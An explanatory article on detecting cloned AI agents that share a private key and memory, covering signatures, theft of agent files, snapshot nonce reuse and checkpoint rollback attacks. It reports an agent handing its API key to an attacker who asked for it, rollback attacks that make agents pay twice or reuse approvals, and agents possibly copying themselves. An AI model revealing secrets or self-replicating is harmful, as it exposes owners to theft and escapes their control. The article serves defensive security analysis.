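# Detecting cloned AI agents that share a private key and memory

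## What is a cloned agent, and what does its signature prove?

An AI agent is a running program that uses a language model to read messages, call tools such as a mail account or a payment service, and keep notes for later. Other programs and companies often recognise it by a digital signature, which it makes with a private key, a secret number usually stored in a file. The agent's notes, instructions and settings are usually files too, so anyone who can read all these files can copy them and start the same agent on another machine. That second instance is a clone if the owner has not authorised it. The original is the instance the owner means to run.

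### How an agent signs a payment order

Suppose a small firm runs an agent that pays its suppliers, and the firm's bank acts only on orders the agent has signed. The firm first generates a pair of matching keys, then gives the private key to the agent and the public key to the bank. NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023), the US government's specification for signatures, describes the procedure and lists electronic funds transfer as one of its uses.

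1. The agent writes the order: "Order 58: pay 400 euros to Hallam Paper."
2. It runs the text through a hash function, a public procedure that condenses any text into a short number, the digest. Change one character and the digest comes out different.
3. It combines the digest with the private key. The result is the signature, which travels to the bank with the order.
4. The bank computes the digest of the order it received and uses the public key to check that digest against the signature.

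With tiny numbers, RSA, one of the three techniques that the standard approves, fits on two lines. Let the public key be the pair $n = 33$, $e = 3$, let the private key be $d = 7$, and suppose the digest of the order is $h = 4$. ("Mod 33" means the remainder after division by 33.)

The agent signs: $s = h^d \bmod n = 4^7 \bmod 33 = 16$.

The bank checks: $s^e \bmod n = 16^3 \bmod 33 = 4$.

The bank gets 4 back, which matches the digest it computed. If someone had changed 400 euros to 4,000 in transit, the bank would have computed a different digest and the check would have failed. Anyone can work out 7 from 33 and 3, so real RSA keys are hundreds of digits long. Real signing also pads the digest first.

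### What the bank learns from a valid signature

The bank now knows that the order arrived unchanged and that someone with the private key signed it, but not how many instances hold that key. The calculation uses only the digest and the key, not anything about the machine that performs it, so a clone that holds the key 7 also gets 16.

According to NIST's digital signature standard, a recipient can use a signature as evidence to a third party that the claimed signatory produced it, a property called non-repudiation. Under the same standard, the system's security depends on keeping the private key secret, and signatories are responsible for guarding it. Once a second instance has the key, a signature still shows that the key was used, but not which agent used it.

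Proofs about agents also assume that an impostor lacks the private key. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026), which proposes a registry of agent identities, analyzes an attack in which a rival bot tries to take over another agent's trading reputation. The bot can try to forge the agent's signature, but without the private key it has a negligible probability of success. It can also present its own registered identity and claim to be the other agent, but the registry then returns the bot's real name. The proof is sound, but it doesn't cover a clone, which has the key and can sign as the agent without forging anything.

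A shared key also makes it harder to assign blame. *Attacks and Defenses in Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) studies agents that hand parts of a task along a chain. It proves a theorem about equivocation, which means signing two statements that cannot both belong to one history. If an auditor holds two different messages from the same sender for the same step of the same task, and both signatures are valid, then the sender is malicious, except with negligible probability. This holds because an honest agent keeps a local record of the steps it has accepted and so signs at most once per step. But if an honest agent is cloned, each instance keeps its own record, so two instances can sign different messages for the same step. The auditor then has the two messages that count as proof of guilt under the theorem, even though the owner may have done nothing worse than lose a file.

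### What a thief has to copy

Someone who has only an agent's private key can sign as the agent but can't carry on its work. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a survey of about 80 sources, distinguishes several things people mean by an agent's identity: the trained model, the configured agent with its instructions and credentials, the running process, and the authority delegated to it by a person or organisation. For cloning, the useful parts to list are the model, instructions, memory and credentials.

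The model is often the easiest part of an agent to clone. Many agents use a model hosted by a provider, so the clone needs only an account with that provider, and the stolen credentials may well give it access to one. A clone of an agent that runs its own model also needs the weights, the numbers that training produced. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on liability for AI agents, points out that an AI can be copied as the weights alone, the weights with the system prompt (the standing instructions), or both of these with the entire conversation so far. Only the fullest copy can continue where the agent stopped, and it still needs the key. Below, "state" means everything apart from the key that the agent needs to continue where it stopped: memory files, counters, session secrets, and instructions. An exact clone has the private key and the complete state, and runs on the same model.

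OpenClaw's *Migration guide* shows which files make up an agent on disk. OpenClaw is software for running a personal agent on one's own computer, and the guide explains how to move the agent to a new machine. The owner must copy two directories, which together hold the settings, stored logins and API keys (passwords for programs), conversation history, WhatsApp and Telegram sessions, memory files, and prompts. The main configuration file is not enough, because the logins are stored in separate databases and folders. After the move, the chat channels should still be connected, without having to be paired again. A thief with the same archive could set up the agent just as easily, which is presumably why the guide recommends encrypting backups and replacing keys after any suspected exposure.

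Zhao and Zhao (2026), in *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents*, define the lasting part of an agent as its identity record, its memory and its "body" of code, prompts and tools, and treat the model and the machine as replaceable. They moved one established agent from a laptop to a desktop and back, then switched it from OpenAI's Codex to Anthropic's Claude Code, and then from Slack to Telegram. Its identity, its memory and the identifiers of 22 past tasks survived every change. The package moved to the desktop held only 76 files. The test shows that an agent's identity and memory can be moved without special equipment, but it covered only one agent, was run by the people who built the software, and gives little evidence of how well the agent behaved afterwards.

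*Internalising the Identity Primitive* (2026) proposes making the weights of an agent's neural network a fixed function of its private key. The Solana blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain, checks this link each time the agent's state changes, which prevents anyone from substituting a different network under the same key. This does not help against cloning, because a thief who has the key can derive the same weights from it.

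### Four things that are not clones

| Case | Private key | State | Owner's permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clone | The original's | The original's, up to the moment of copying | No |
| Another agent on the same model | Its own | Its own | Yes, from its own owner |
| Impostor with a stolen access token | None | None | No |
| Authorised replica | The original's, or one of its own | Some or all of the original's | Yes |
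| Original restored from backup | The original's | An older version | Yes |

Two agents on the same model may write alike and make the same mistakes. Otsuka and colleagues would say the agents share an identity at the model level. But the agents hold different keys, so a verifier (the party that checks a signature and decides whether to rely on it) can easily tell them apart.

An access token is a string of characters that a service accepts in place of a password, usually for a limited time. Someone who steals an ordinary token can use it until it expires or the service cancels it, but cannot sign the firm's payment orders. A stricter kind of token works only with a fresh signature on each request, so a stolen token is useless without the matching private key. This is a good defence against token thieves but not against a clone, which has both the token and the key.

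An authorised replica is harder to separate from a clone, because the two may be identical byte for byte. An owner might run a replica to share the load, or to keep the service up when a machine fails. The owner's decision makes the replica authorised, and the copied files need not contain any trace of that decision. Zhao and Zhao observe that a directory copied to two servers carries the same identifier on both, and write that "Copying memory does not copy authority." Their software, Enoch, enforces this principle for planned moves by raising an authority number and blocking the instance left behind. In their supervised study, all fourteen installations that had handed over their state refused to run again, but they refused because their own code checked the block, and a thief can edit that code. Zhao and Zhao say that their guarantees do not cover a malicious copy with working credentials.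 To stop one, outside services would have to check the authority number themselves, or someone would have to cancel the credentials or run a separate authority service.

An original agent restored from a backup can also contradict itself. Say the firm's disk fails after order 58 and the owner restores a backup made after order 55. Returning to an earlier saved state like this is called a rollback. The agent still has the right key and the right owner, but it may now send the bank a second, different "order 56", as a clone might. OpenClaw warns that restoring old state can also put WhatsApp's changing secrets out of step, and that it rolls back the record of approvals and delivered messages. Any method that looks for contradictions will therefore flag some honest owners who have only restored a backup.

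### When the two histories part

A clone that has not yet done anything has the same history as the original. Then the original receives an invoice, the clone receives an instruction from the thief, and their memories differ from there on. That point is the fork. (Zhao and Zhao use the word for something else, the deliberate creation of a new agent with an identity of its own.)

After the fork, the two instances can contradict each other, and a verifier can look for these contradictions. A sequence number is a counter in each signed message that must increase with every message, like the 58 in the payment order. If the bank receives two different orders numbered 59, it knows something is wrong, but not which order came from the original. A witness is an independent party that records or countersigns the messages it has seen, so that two verifiers who received conflicting versions can discover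 the conflict. Revocation is a public declaration that a key is no longer valid from a given point on. It shuts out both the clone and the original, since they use the same key.

### How the 2026 literature states the problem

Otsuka and colleagues list cloning among the gaps that no current technology closes. They write that a credential can show which model is running and that a trusted operator issued it, but not that the identity is "unique across instances". In their example, one agent identity runs as hundreds of simultaneous instances, each presenting the same credential, to inflate a vote or a reputation score. This differs slightly from theft because the culprit may be the agent's own operator, in which case protecting the key more carefully would not help.

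The survey describes some partial remedies. Special hardware can tie a credential to a protected part of one processor, which makes cloning harder, but an attacker can replicate the protected program on other machines. Monitoring can detect odd behaviour, and limits on the rate of requests make mass copying harder, but neither proves that only one instance exists. The survey bases these points on how the technology works and doesn't estimate how often agents are cloned. It cites an industry report by the software company Gravitee in which 45.6% of organisations ran their agents on shared API keys, so one credential already represented several agents without any theft.

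*Problem Statement for Human-Anchored Agent Identity, Delegation, and Provenance* (Beyer, 2026) focuses on the person responsible for an agent. People can copy agents between platforms, but no mechanism tracks how the copies are descended from one another or linked to the human who authorised the first. Others therefore cannot tell which instances are legitimate, which are out of date and which someone made without consent. Beyer calls this problem uncontrolled replication and deliberately proposes no protocol to solve it.

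Beyer's proposal is an Internet-Draft, a working document in the repository of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards. According to the IETF's *Internet-Drafts* page, anyone can write one, the opinions are the author's alone, and a draft does not necessarily have any standing unless, for instance, a working group adopts it or the IETF approves it as an RFC, the series in which its standards appear. Beyer's is an individual draft with no listed working group and no IETF endorsement, and it expires on 3 October 2026.

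A companion draft, *Architecture for Human-Anchored Agent Identity, Delegation, and Provenance* (Beyer, 2026), treats replicas as normal if each can show a valid chain of delegation back to a responsible human, and adds that replication "must not create new authority". Beyer expects such constraints to let others distinguish authorised instances from unauthorised copies. If the owner gives every replica its own key and lists those keys, others can identify a copy with an unlisted key. But an exact clone of a listed replica has that replica's key and delegation documents, so its chain leads back to the same human.

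## How do an agent's key and memory get copied?

Malware can steal an agent's private key and much of its state together, because they are often stored in the same folder. Leaks from someone else's server tend to expose only a credential. Owners also make many of the copies themselves when they move, snapshot and restore the machines their agents run on.

### Malware that takes the whole folder

In February 2026 the security company Hudson Rock reported that an infostealer had copied a victim's OpenClaw files. An infostealer is malware that searches a computer for passwords and other secrets and sends them to its operator. This one collected files by extension and directory name, and OpenClaw's folder matched, although the malware had no special routine for AI agents. Hudson Rock's chief technology officer told The Hacker News that the malware was probably a variant of Vidar, an off-the-shelf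 stealer active since late 2018.

| Stolen file | Contents | What a thief could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| openclaw.json | Gateway token, email address, location of the workspace | Connect to the victim's agent from outside if its port is open, or pose as the victim's client |
| device.json | The device's public and private keys | Sign as the victim's device, and perhaps reach encrypted logs or paired cloud services |
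| soul.md | The agent's standing instructions and limits | Give a second instance the same behaviour |
| AGENTS.md, MEMORY.md | Further instructions and the agent's notes | Read about the victim's life, and give a second instance the same memory |

The gateway is the OpenClaw program that accepts connections to the agent. According to OpenClaw's documentation, whoever connects must sign a challenge, a fresh value that the gateway sends each time. An eavesdropper who has recorded an old signature therefore cannot reuse it, but a thief with the private key can sign the new challenge. *Ed25519 Device Authentication*, a set of notes on OpenClaw's source code, shows that the software computes a device's identifier from its public key, so the thief's machine would also have the same identifier as the original.

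Neither Hudson Rock nor The Hacker News reports that anyone used the stolen files, whether to run a clone or for anything else. Hudson Rock mentions a possible "total compromise" of the victim's digital identity, but this comes from a risk assessment by the company's own AI system, not something it observed. It's also unclear whether the thief had enough for an exact clone, because the files that Hudson Rock names do not include the conversation history or the WhatsApp and Telegram sessions, which an owner has to copy to move an agent completely. The stolen key identifies a device within OpenClaw, so a thief could not use it alone to sign a payment order that a bank would accept.

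Still, the case settles one practical question. A thief needs no interest in AI agents to end up with most of one.

### When only a credential leaks

Moltbook is a social network on which AI agents post and comment. In *Hacking Moltbook*, the security company Wiz describes how its researchers browsed the site as ordinary visitors and, within minutes, found a database key in the code that the site sends to every browser. Supabase, the database service behind Moltbook, designs such keys to be public and relies on separate rules to limit which rows each visitor can see. Moltbook had not set any of these rules, so anyone could read and change the whole database, including access tokens for 1.5 million agents.

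An outsider with one of these tokens could fully impersonate the agent on Moltbook, posting and sending messages as the agent, but would not get its private key or the memory files on its owner's computer. The damage could still spread beyond Moltbook, because the database also contained private messages in which some agents had sent each other OpenAI API keys.

Wiz reported the flaw at 22:06 UTC on 31 January 2026. Moltbook closed the table of tokens 83 minutes later and finished the repairs by 01:00. Wiz reports no misuse by others, although a second researcher had found the same flaw independently. Closing a table does not cancel tokens already copied from it, and Wiz's timeline does not mention replacing the tokens.

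In the second case, the misuse lasted for weeks. METR (2026), an organisation that tests the abilities of AI models, describes the theft of one of its own API keys in March 2026. A researcher was running agents on a personal rented server that was meant to require a Google login. A fault in the AI-written login code silently switched the check off, leaving the server open to the internet for several days. An attacker found it, probably by searching lists of newly registered websites, and asked an agent for its API key, which the agent gave. The attacker also installed their own login key on the server so that they could come back.

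Over three weeks the attacker used about $600,000 worth of model credits. The model's developer had given METR the credits for free, so METR received no bill and the key had no spending limit. METR's staff were used to very heavy usage and frequent spurious error messages, and their dashboard did not show every user the requests the provider had rejected. They caught the theft when they realised that no evaluation accounted for a large rise in usage. METR then replaced the credentials and found no other compromise.

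The stolen key was valid on every request, so the volume of requests was the only clue. A clone that signs two or three payment orders a month would not send enough requests to stand out. An attacker might steal a signing key the same way. If an agent can open the file that holds its private key, anyone who can give the agent instructions may be able to persuade it to reveal the key.

### Moves and snapshots

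An owner who moves an agent to a new computer makes an exact copy on purpose. The first step in OpenClaw's migration guide is to stop the gateway on the old machine, so that files don't change during copying. The old machine still has all its files after the move, so if the owner restarts the gateway there, or never stopped it, two instances run with the same key. Zhao and Zhao's software blocks the old instance for this reason, but a plain copy of the folders has no such block. An agent with access to its own files could in principle run the same copying commands itself. The UK AI Security Institute tests models in simulated settings for the skills that self-replication would require, but success there doesn't establish that an agent could escape and keep running against real defences.

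Snapshots make copying faster still. A virtual machine is a computer simulated in software, and a snapshot saves its disk and memory at one moment, including every running program. Cloud providers use snapshots because starting software from scratch is slow. *Restoring Uniqueness in MicroVM Snapshots* (2021), by engineers at Amazon's cloud company AWS, cites a finding that initialising the code takes 25% to 95% of the start-up time. The engineers resumed a machine from a snapshot in as little as 4 milliseconds. A provider can therefore initialise a program once and start as many machines from the snapshot as it needs.

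Agent developers can do the same. *Safe to Resume?* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes how this works at E2B, a company that provides isolated machines, called sandboxes, in which agents run code. E2B briefly pauses a sandbox, saves its files and memory, and lets it continue. The developer can then start any number of new sandboxes from the saved state, which E2B keeps until someone deletes it. If the saved files or memory include the agent's private key, every new sandbox has it too.

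These sandboxes are authorised replicas if the owner starts them and clones if someone else does. The snapshot itself can also be stolen, and is sometimes more useful to an attacker than the agent's folder. The AWS engineers point out that taking a snapshot writes the contents of memory to storage, including any secret the programmer had deliberately kept off the disk.

### How two copies can give away the key

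Snapshots cause a further problem even when nothing is stolen. Programs usually get random numbers from a generator that computes a long sequence from an unpredictable seed. The same internal state always produces the same sequence, and a snapshot saves that state, so two machines resumed from it may draw the same "random" numbers. AWS warns in *Working with snapshots* that all machines started from one image share any identifiers, secrets and random seeds that the program created before the snapshot.

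For some signature methods, one repeated number is enough to lose the private key. ECDSA, another of the three techniques in NIST's standard, is an example. For every signature the signer draws a secret number $k$, the nonce, and derives a public number $r$ from it. If $x$ is the private key and $h$ the digest of the message, the signer computes

$$s = k^{-1}(h + xr) \bmod n$$

and sends $r$ and $s$ as the signature. Here $n$ is a fixed public prime, and $k^{-1}$ is the number that gives 1 when multiplied by $k$ (mod $n$).

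An outsider who sees one signature has one equation with two unknowns, $k$ and $x$. A second signature normally adds a new equation but also a new $k$, so the outsider is no further on. If both signatures use the same $k$, there are two equations for two unknowns. *DSA Nonce Vulnerabilities* (2026) works through the solution for DSA, an older method whose equation has the same form. Subtracting one equation from the other removes $x$ and leaves

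$$k = (h_1 - h_2)(s_1 - s_2)^{-1} \bmod n.$$

The outsider then puts $k$ back into the first equation:

$$x = (s_1 k - h_1)\,r^{-1} \bmod n.$$

Two replicas of the payment agent resume from the same snapshot, with $n = 23$ and the private key $x = 7$. Both draw $k = 5$, which we assume gives $r = 9$. The inverse $k^{-1}$ is 14, because $5 \times 14 = 70$, which leaves 1 after division by 23. The first replica signs an order with digest 12, and the second signs one with digest 2.

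First replica: $s_1 = 14 \times (12 + 7 \times 9) \bmod 23 = 15$.

Second replica: $s_2 = 14 \times (2 + 7 \times 9) \bmod 23 = 13$.

The bank, or anyone else who sees both signed orders, can now calculate:

$k = (12 - 2) / (15 - 13) = 5$

$x = (15 \times 5 - 12) / 9 = 63 / 9 = 7$

(The divisions happen to come out even here. In general they are divisions mod $n$, which a computer does just as quickly with numbers of realistic size.)

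The owner has started two legitimate replicas and no one has broken into either, but a stranger has the private key. The stranger can sign payment orders but doesn't have the agent's memory. If both replicas sign the same text, their signatures are identical, so the signatures don't show that there are two replicas.

A repeated nonce is easy to spot. *ECDSA Cracking Methods* (2025) explains that two signatures under one key with the same $r$ must have used the same nonce. A verifier that finds this in two different orders has good evidence of copied state or a broken nonce generator. Unfortunately, anyone who saw both orders, including the verifier, can also work out the private key.

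Sony lost the signing key of its PlayStation 3 through a repeated nonce, without any cloning. According to ImperialViolet (2013), a blog on cryptography, the company seems to have picked one number and written it into the code. Ristenpart and Yilek (2010), in *When Good Randomness Goes Bad*, showed that snapshots can cause the same failure on a normal web server. They started the Apache web server with a DSA key, took a snapshot, and resumed it five times while a script tried to connect every tenth of a second. They then compared all ten pairs of runs. With VirtualBox as the virtual-machine program, the server repeated the nonce in all ten pairs. With VMware, it did so in zero to six pairs, depending on the set-up.

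Apache could also repeat a nonce, even though it mixed the current time and some other values into the generator before each connection. A resumed machine starts with the clock reading from the snapshot, and both virtualization programs often let the server answer requests before they had corrected the clock. If a script connected early enough, the time and the other values were the same as before, so the nonce was too. Web browsers had a similar weakness. Firefox sent the same secret to two different sites after a reset, unless the user moved the mouse enough before connecting to add fresh randomness.

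Operating systems have improved since these experiments. *Not-So-Random Numbers in Virtualized Linux and the Whirlwind RNG* (2014) found that Linux's own random number generator could still repeat its output exactly after each resume. Newer versions of Linux read an identifier that the virtual-machine software changes on every resume. The Firecracker page *random for clones* dates this support to Linux 5.18 for most machines. Firecracker, which AWS uses to run these machines, sets the identifier to a new 16-byte random value, and Linux uses that value to refresh its generator.

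Linux's fix repairs the operating system's random number generator but not the ones inside other programs. Many programs take a seed from the operating system once, when they start, and then generate their own numbers for speed, so a new seed in the operating system doesn't change a sequence that is already running. Chalios (2022), an AWS engineer, pointed out in the conference talk *#snapsafe* that these other generators and identifiers were still the same in every clone after Linux had added its fix. AWS now supplies a patched version of OpenSSL, the cryptographic library that many programs use, and tells customers to create unique values only after a machine has started.

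A better remedy for signatures is to stop relying on random nonces. Under RFC 6979, an internet standard described in *Sleep Reveals the Nonce* (2026), the signer computes the ECDSA nonce from the message and the private key, so different messages get different nonces even on identical machines. Ed25519 signatures work similarly. OpenClaw's device keys are Ed25519 keys, so two copies of an OpenClaw agent would not expose their device key by signing different messages with the same nonce.

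### Restoring an agent to an earlier point

Agent frameworks also save checkpoints, which let an agent resume after a crash or try a different approach. Usually one instance stops before the next one starts, but the history still forks, as it does when an owner restores a backup. If an agent pays an invoice after a checkpoint and is then restored from it, the agent has no record of the payment even though the money has left the account.

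Wu and colleagues reviewed twelve checkpoint systems and found that they save different things. LangGraph, a framework for building agents, saves the agent's messages and progress. The coding agent Cline saves the project files and lets the user restore these and the task history separately. E2B saves the whole machine. A partial restore can put an agent in a state it was never in before. In one attack that Wu and colleagues built, an agent removes malware from a project and the cleaned files pass a security check. A malicious add-on then causes an error, and the user restores the earlier files, which brings the malware back. The agent still has the record that the check was passed, so it releases the infected project. *DeltaBox* (2026) describes a milder form of the problem, in which a rollback undoes changes to files but leaves running programs with their newer memory.

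To measure how often recovery fails in normal use, Wu and colleagues replayed 347 recorded tasks on each of five systems, for a total of 1,735 runs. Failures were common, and the most frequent kinds differed between systems. The attacks required a hostile add-on or service, but the attacker never tampered with a checkpoint.

The clearest case involves payments. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent that pays through a simulated bank, which prevents accidental repeats by allowing only one transfer per payment reference. The agent pays Bob $500, then crashes when a service Bob controls returns a malformed receipt. The framework restores the checkpoint from before the payment, and the agent pays again. This time it generates a new reference, so the bank processes it as a new payment. The agent paid twice in all ten trials with a restore and in none of the ten without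 one.

An ordinary program would have repeated its request exactly, and the bank would have caught the duplicate. Language models often produce different text from the same input, even at the setting meant to remove randomness, because small rounding differences in the hardware can change the output. Two instances that resume from one checkpoint can therefore act differently even if they receive identical instructions. Ten trials with one fairly small model, Qwen3-32B, are not enough to estimate how often a deployed agent would pay twice, and a more careful agent might check the account first. But Zheng and colleagues also collected reports of repeated tool calls and similar faults from users of twelve agent frameworks, so the basic problem also occurs outside their test.

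A second attack used an approval that should work only once. A manager approves the deletion of one customer's data, and the agent uses the approval. A dishonest employee then restores the agent to its state before it used the approval and tells it to delete another customer's data. Both attempts succeeded when the server checked only that the approval had a valid signature. When the server kept its own list of used approvals, it rejected every attempt to reuse one. A clone copied before the approval was used would also hold that approval, and the list would block whichever instance used it second, even if that was the original.

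Zheng and colleagues propose a filter that would compare an agent's requests after a restore with a log of its earlier actions, but they had not built it. There is little other work. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with long-term memory, found any rollback mechanism in only 27 of the 435 works it covered.

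## Why can a verifier not tell an exact copy from the original?

Suppose a thief copies the payment agent's files just after order 58 and starts the copy on another machine. An agent then contacts the bank, and the bank wants to know whether it is the original. The bank can ask anything it likes, choose each question in light of earlier answers, and check every signature. At this point no such test can separate the two instances:

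1. Both have the same private key $k$, the same state $s$ and the same program, including the language model.
2. A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so each question has many possible answers, some likelier than others. How likely each answer is depends on the key, the state, the program and the conversation so far. None of these differs between the instances.
3. The two instances are therefore equally likely to give any particular first answer. After the same first answer, the bank is equally likely to ask any particular second question, and so on to the end of the conversation.
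4. The bank accepts after some conversations and rejects after others. Every conversation is equally likely with either instance, so the bank accepts both with the same probability $p$.

In symbols, a conversation with questions $q_1, \dots, q_n$ and answers $a_1, \dots, a_n$ has the probability

$$\Pr(q_1, a_1, \dots, q_n, a_n) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} V(q_i \mid \text{earlier turns}) \; R(a_i \mid q_i, \text{earlier turns}, k, s).$$

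Here $V$ describes how the bank chooses its questions, and $R$ describes how the program answers them. The original and the clone have the same $k$, $s$ and $R$, so the product is the same for both.

A test that accepts the original 99 times in 100 also accepts the clone 99 times in 100. A stricter test that rejects half of all clones also rejects the original half the time. Asking more questions or using more computing power doesn't help, because the argument holds for any amount of either. The argument assumes that the bank judges by messages alone, that both instances get the same inputs (including whatever their tools return), and that the key is ordinary data, which anyone can copy. Keys stored in quantum states would be an exception.

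The original's and the clone's memories diverge once the copy is made. If the original then sends order 59 and the bank asks for the amount of the latest order, only the original can answer. But the bank is only comparing the answer with its own record. If the clone had sent order 59 first, the clone would answer correctly and the original would fail.

### What counts as proof of a copy

*Automatically Detecting the Misuse of Secrets* (Milner, Cremers and colleagues, 2017) explains when the participants in a protocol can be certain that someone has stolen a key. (A revised version, last updated in January 2026, is titled *Automatically Detecting Compromised Secrets*.) The attacker in its model can remove messages from the network, send others, and steal any part of a participant's stored state, once or repeatedly, and stealing all of it gives the attacker a clone of that participant.

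They wanted alarms that are never false, so that software could revoke a key at once without waiting for a person to judge the case. They call a protocol sound if, in every possible run $tr$ and for every key $k$,

$$\text{detect}(k) \in tr \;\Rightarrow\; \text{compromise}(k) \in tr.$$

Soundness means that whenever someone raises an alarm about a key, an attacker has stolen that key. It doesn't require an alarm after every theft, so a protocol that never raises one is also sound, though useless.

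Under any protocol, the bank can't raise a sound alarm if all its stored records, including orders, counters, and past messages, could also have arisen without a theft. Any procedure that raises an alarm from these records could also raise it when no theft has occurred. Several banks that pool their records face the same limit, and can raise a sound alarm only if no honest run could have produced the combined record.

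Milner and colleagues prove that evidence of this sort always takes one of three forms:

- A message that no honest participant would ever send. Their example is a signed note reading "I compromised this secret", which they don't expect to see in practice.
- Messages that are each valid but can't belong to one history, such as two different orders numbered 59. Anyone who has kept the earlier order can notice this, and can show both orders to others as proof.
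- A use of the key that its owner did not make. If the agent's own records end at order 58 and the bank statement lists an order 59, the agent knows that someone else signed it. The bank can't know this, and the agent can't prove it to the bank, since it might be denying an order it did send.

Except for the thief's confession, all of this requires someone to keep a record of past events. *Detecting the misuse of secrets* (2018), an Oxford doctoral thesis on the same work, concludes that protocols that detect misuse must keep state. A bank that checks each signature but keeps no record of the order will never discover a careful clone.

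Milner and colleagues draw design advice from these results. Each message should depend on the ones before it and contain a unique value that an attacker can't predict. Otherwise a thief could hold the next conversation in advance and then stop without leaving a trace. Data that might reveal a conflict should reach as many parties as possible, and the owner of a key should be able to see how others use it. In the payment example, every order would refer to the previous one, and the bank would regularly send the agent a list of all orders it had received.

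Milner and colleagues applied this advice to the Common Access Card, the identity card of US defence personnel, which also opens doors. In their version, the card creates a new pair of keys at each visit and leaves the door's server a commitment, a signed value that the card can follow up at its next visit only if it still has the matching new key. If a thief copies everything on the card but the real card opens a door before the thief uses the copy, the server catches the copy at its first attempt. If the thief goes first, the copy gets in, but the server detects the cloning as soon as the real card returns. They checked these guarantees with Tamarin, a program for analysing security protocols.

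The result applies to an agent that deals with one bank, one order at a time. It applies less well to agents that hold several conversations at once, because the Tamarin models allow a participant only one session at a time with the same partner. The models also don't cover an honest participant restoring an old backup, which would set off the same alarm.

### Three conditions for a conflict

A careful clone follows the protocol and never reveals that it is a copy, so a verifier can prove it exists only by finding a conflict between its history and the original's. Verifiers can detect such a conflict only when three conditions all hold. If any one fails, a single honest agent could have produced the same records.

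1. Both instances act after the fork. If only one of them signs orders, the bank has one unbroken series of orders.
2. Traces of their actions reach a common point, where someone can compare them. This could be a single bank, two banks that exchange records, or the original itself when it reads its bank statement.
3. The protocol makes the two records incompatible. If orders have no numbers and don't refer to earlier orders, one order from the original and one from the clone are simply two orders.

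A thief who only wants information can avoid meeting the first condition by running the clone offline and asking it about the firm's suppliers, prices and bank balance. The clone signs nothing and contacts no one, so there is nothing to detect. Milner and colleagues regard such a theft as fundamentally undetectable. The clone could be detected if it logs in to the firm's mail account for newer messages, because the mail provider can see the login.

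A clone can also wait until the original has stopped, perhaps because the firm has retired it or the thief has disabled its machine. The clone then signs orders 59 and 60, and the bank sees no gap or duplicate. If the clone also behaves as the original would have, then in Milner and colleagues' words the attacker has "completely taken over the life of the original owner". If the machine was only disabled, the takeover lasts until someone repairs it. The original then restarts with order 58 as its latest and signs a second order 59.

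Other clones avoid the original's partners. Suppose the original keeps working with the firm's bank while the clone uses the same key to borrow from a second bank. Neither bank's record contains an error. Comparing records would help the banks only if the agent numbers all its orders in one series. If it keeps a separate count for each bank, as many protocols do, the two records don't contradict each other.

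The most thorough thief leaves malware on the original's machine to copy its state after every order, so the clone can answer any question about recent events. This doesn't hide the clone's own orders. If the clone signs order 60, the original has no record of it and will later sign a different order 60. To prevent that, the thief must also write the clone's order into the original's memory, or intercept messages so that the original's count advances too (Milner and colleagues show how an attacker with both sides' keys can do this to a simple counter). The two instances then share the same history again, and it matches the bank's record, though the firm might still notice that money is missing.

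### Network addresses and questions about memory

A network address isn't part of the copied files, so the argument about messages doesn't cover it. If the payment agent has always connected from an office in Lyon and now connects from elsewhere, the bank has some reason to be suspicious. But a thief with malware on the original's machine can send the clone's orders through that machine, so they arrive from the usual address. Honest agents also change address when their owners move them, and an owner who runs replicas in several data centres has several addresses at once. An unfamiliar address is a good reason to call the owner, but it doesn't prove there is a clone.

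Questions about the past are a worse test. The clone has the original's memory up to the moment of copying, so it can answer questions about earlier events as well as the original can. Only questions about later events can distinguish the two, and the bank can check the answers only if it took part in those events. An honest agent may also fail the test, because agents often shorten old notes to save space and a language model can make errors when recalling what remains.

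### Behavioural fingerprints

*Who is the 'I' in AI?* proposes monitoring an agent's behavior over time. A registry records what the agent's owner declared about the model, and a monitor compares this with measurements such as response time, the share of requests refused, and average trade size. In one example, the declared response time is under 200 milliseconds, but the response time measured over 30 days is 220 milliseconds, which raises a flag.

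The method is meant to detect when an agent's owner or an attacker has secretly swapped its model. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* proves that the monitor detects such a swap if the new model shifts at least one measured quantity by more than a set tolerance. A corollary states that an attacker escapes detection exactly when every measured quantity stays within its tolerance. An exact clone runs the same model, so the theorem doesn't apply to it, and just after copying, all its measured quantities are within tolerance. The framework's theorem against impersonation, described earlier, doesn't cover clones either.

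A thief may of course use the clone for things the original never did. Even then the monitor may see little, because it measures everything done under one identity together. If the original sends 98 orders averaging 400 euros and the clone adds two orders of 900 euros, the average rises only to

$$\frac{98 \times 400 + 2 \times 900}{100} = 410 \text{ euros}.$$

*Who is the 'I' in AI?* recommends measuring more quantities and setting each tolerance by a statistical rule. That would catch more thieves, but it would also flag more honest agents whose firms have just changed suppliers. Milner and colleagues distinguish their work from anomaly detection for this reason. Anomaly detection looks for behaviour that is allowed but unlikely, so it typically produces false alarms, which make an automatic response hard to justify.

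### AgentDID and the shared conversation

*AgentDID* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) has the verifier check the agent's current condition in addition to the usual check of its key. The agent has an identifier on a blockchain, where anyone can look up its public key. It also has signed credentials that describe its model, tools and abilities.

1. The verifier sends a fresh random number, and the agent signs it together with its credentials.
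2. The verifier sets a small task with a time limit. In the example, the agent has to summarise a text, look up the date and compute a digest of the text, using named tools for the last two.
3. If the two have talked before, each computes a digest of their whole conversation. The agent signs its digest, and the verifier compares it with its own.

A new clone passes all of these checks. It has the key and the credentials, it can do the task with the same model and tools, and its copy of the conversation gives the same digest.

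Comparing digests becomes useful after the fork. If the original has exchanged even one more message with the bank, the clone's digest no longer matches. This works better than questions about memory, because it covers the complete conversation and doesn't depend on the model's recall. The comparison took less than one second of a procedure that lasted about 13.5 seconds, even with 50 pairs of agents running at once. But if the clone contacts the bank first, it will pass and the original will then fail. A mismatch can also result from a restart or a fault, since Xu and colleagues designed the check to find agents that have lost part of a conversation in those ways. The check also requires an earlier conversation, so a verifier that has never dealt with the agent can't use it.

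Xu and colleagues prove that an attacker has only a negligible chance of passing as another agent or misreporting an agent's condition, even if the attacker controls the network and any number of agents. However, the proof considers only three ways to forge an identity: signing without the private key, inventing a credential, and changing the public key on record. It does not cover clones, which sign with a copy of the private key. Their prototype keeps its keys in a local file, where malware might find them, and their experiments measured cost and speed, not resistance to attack.

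### Model weights derived from the private key

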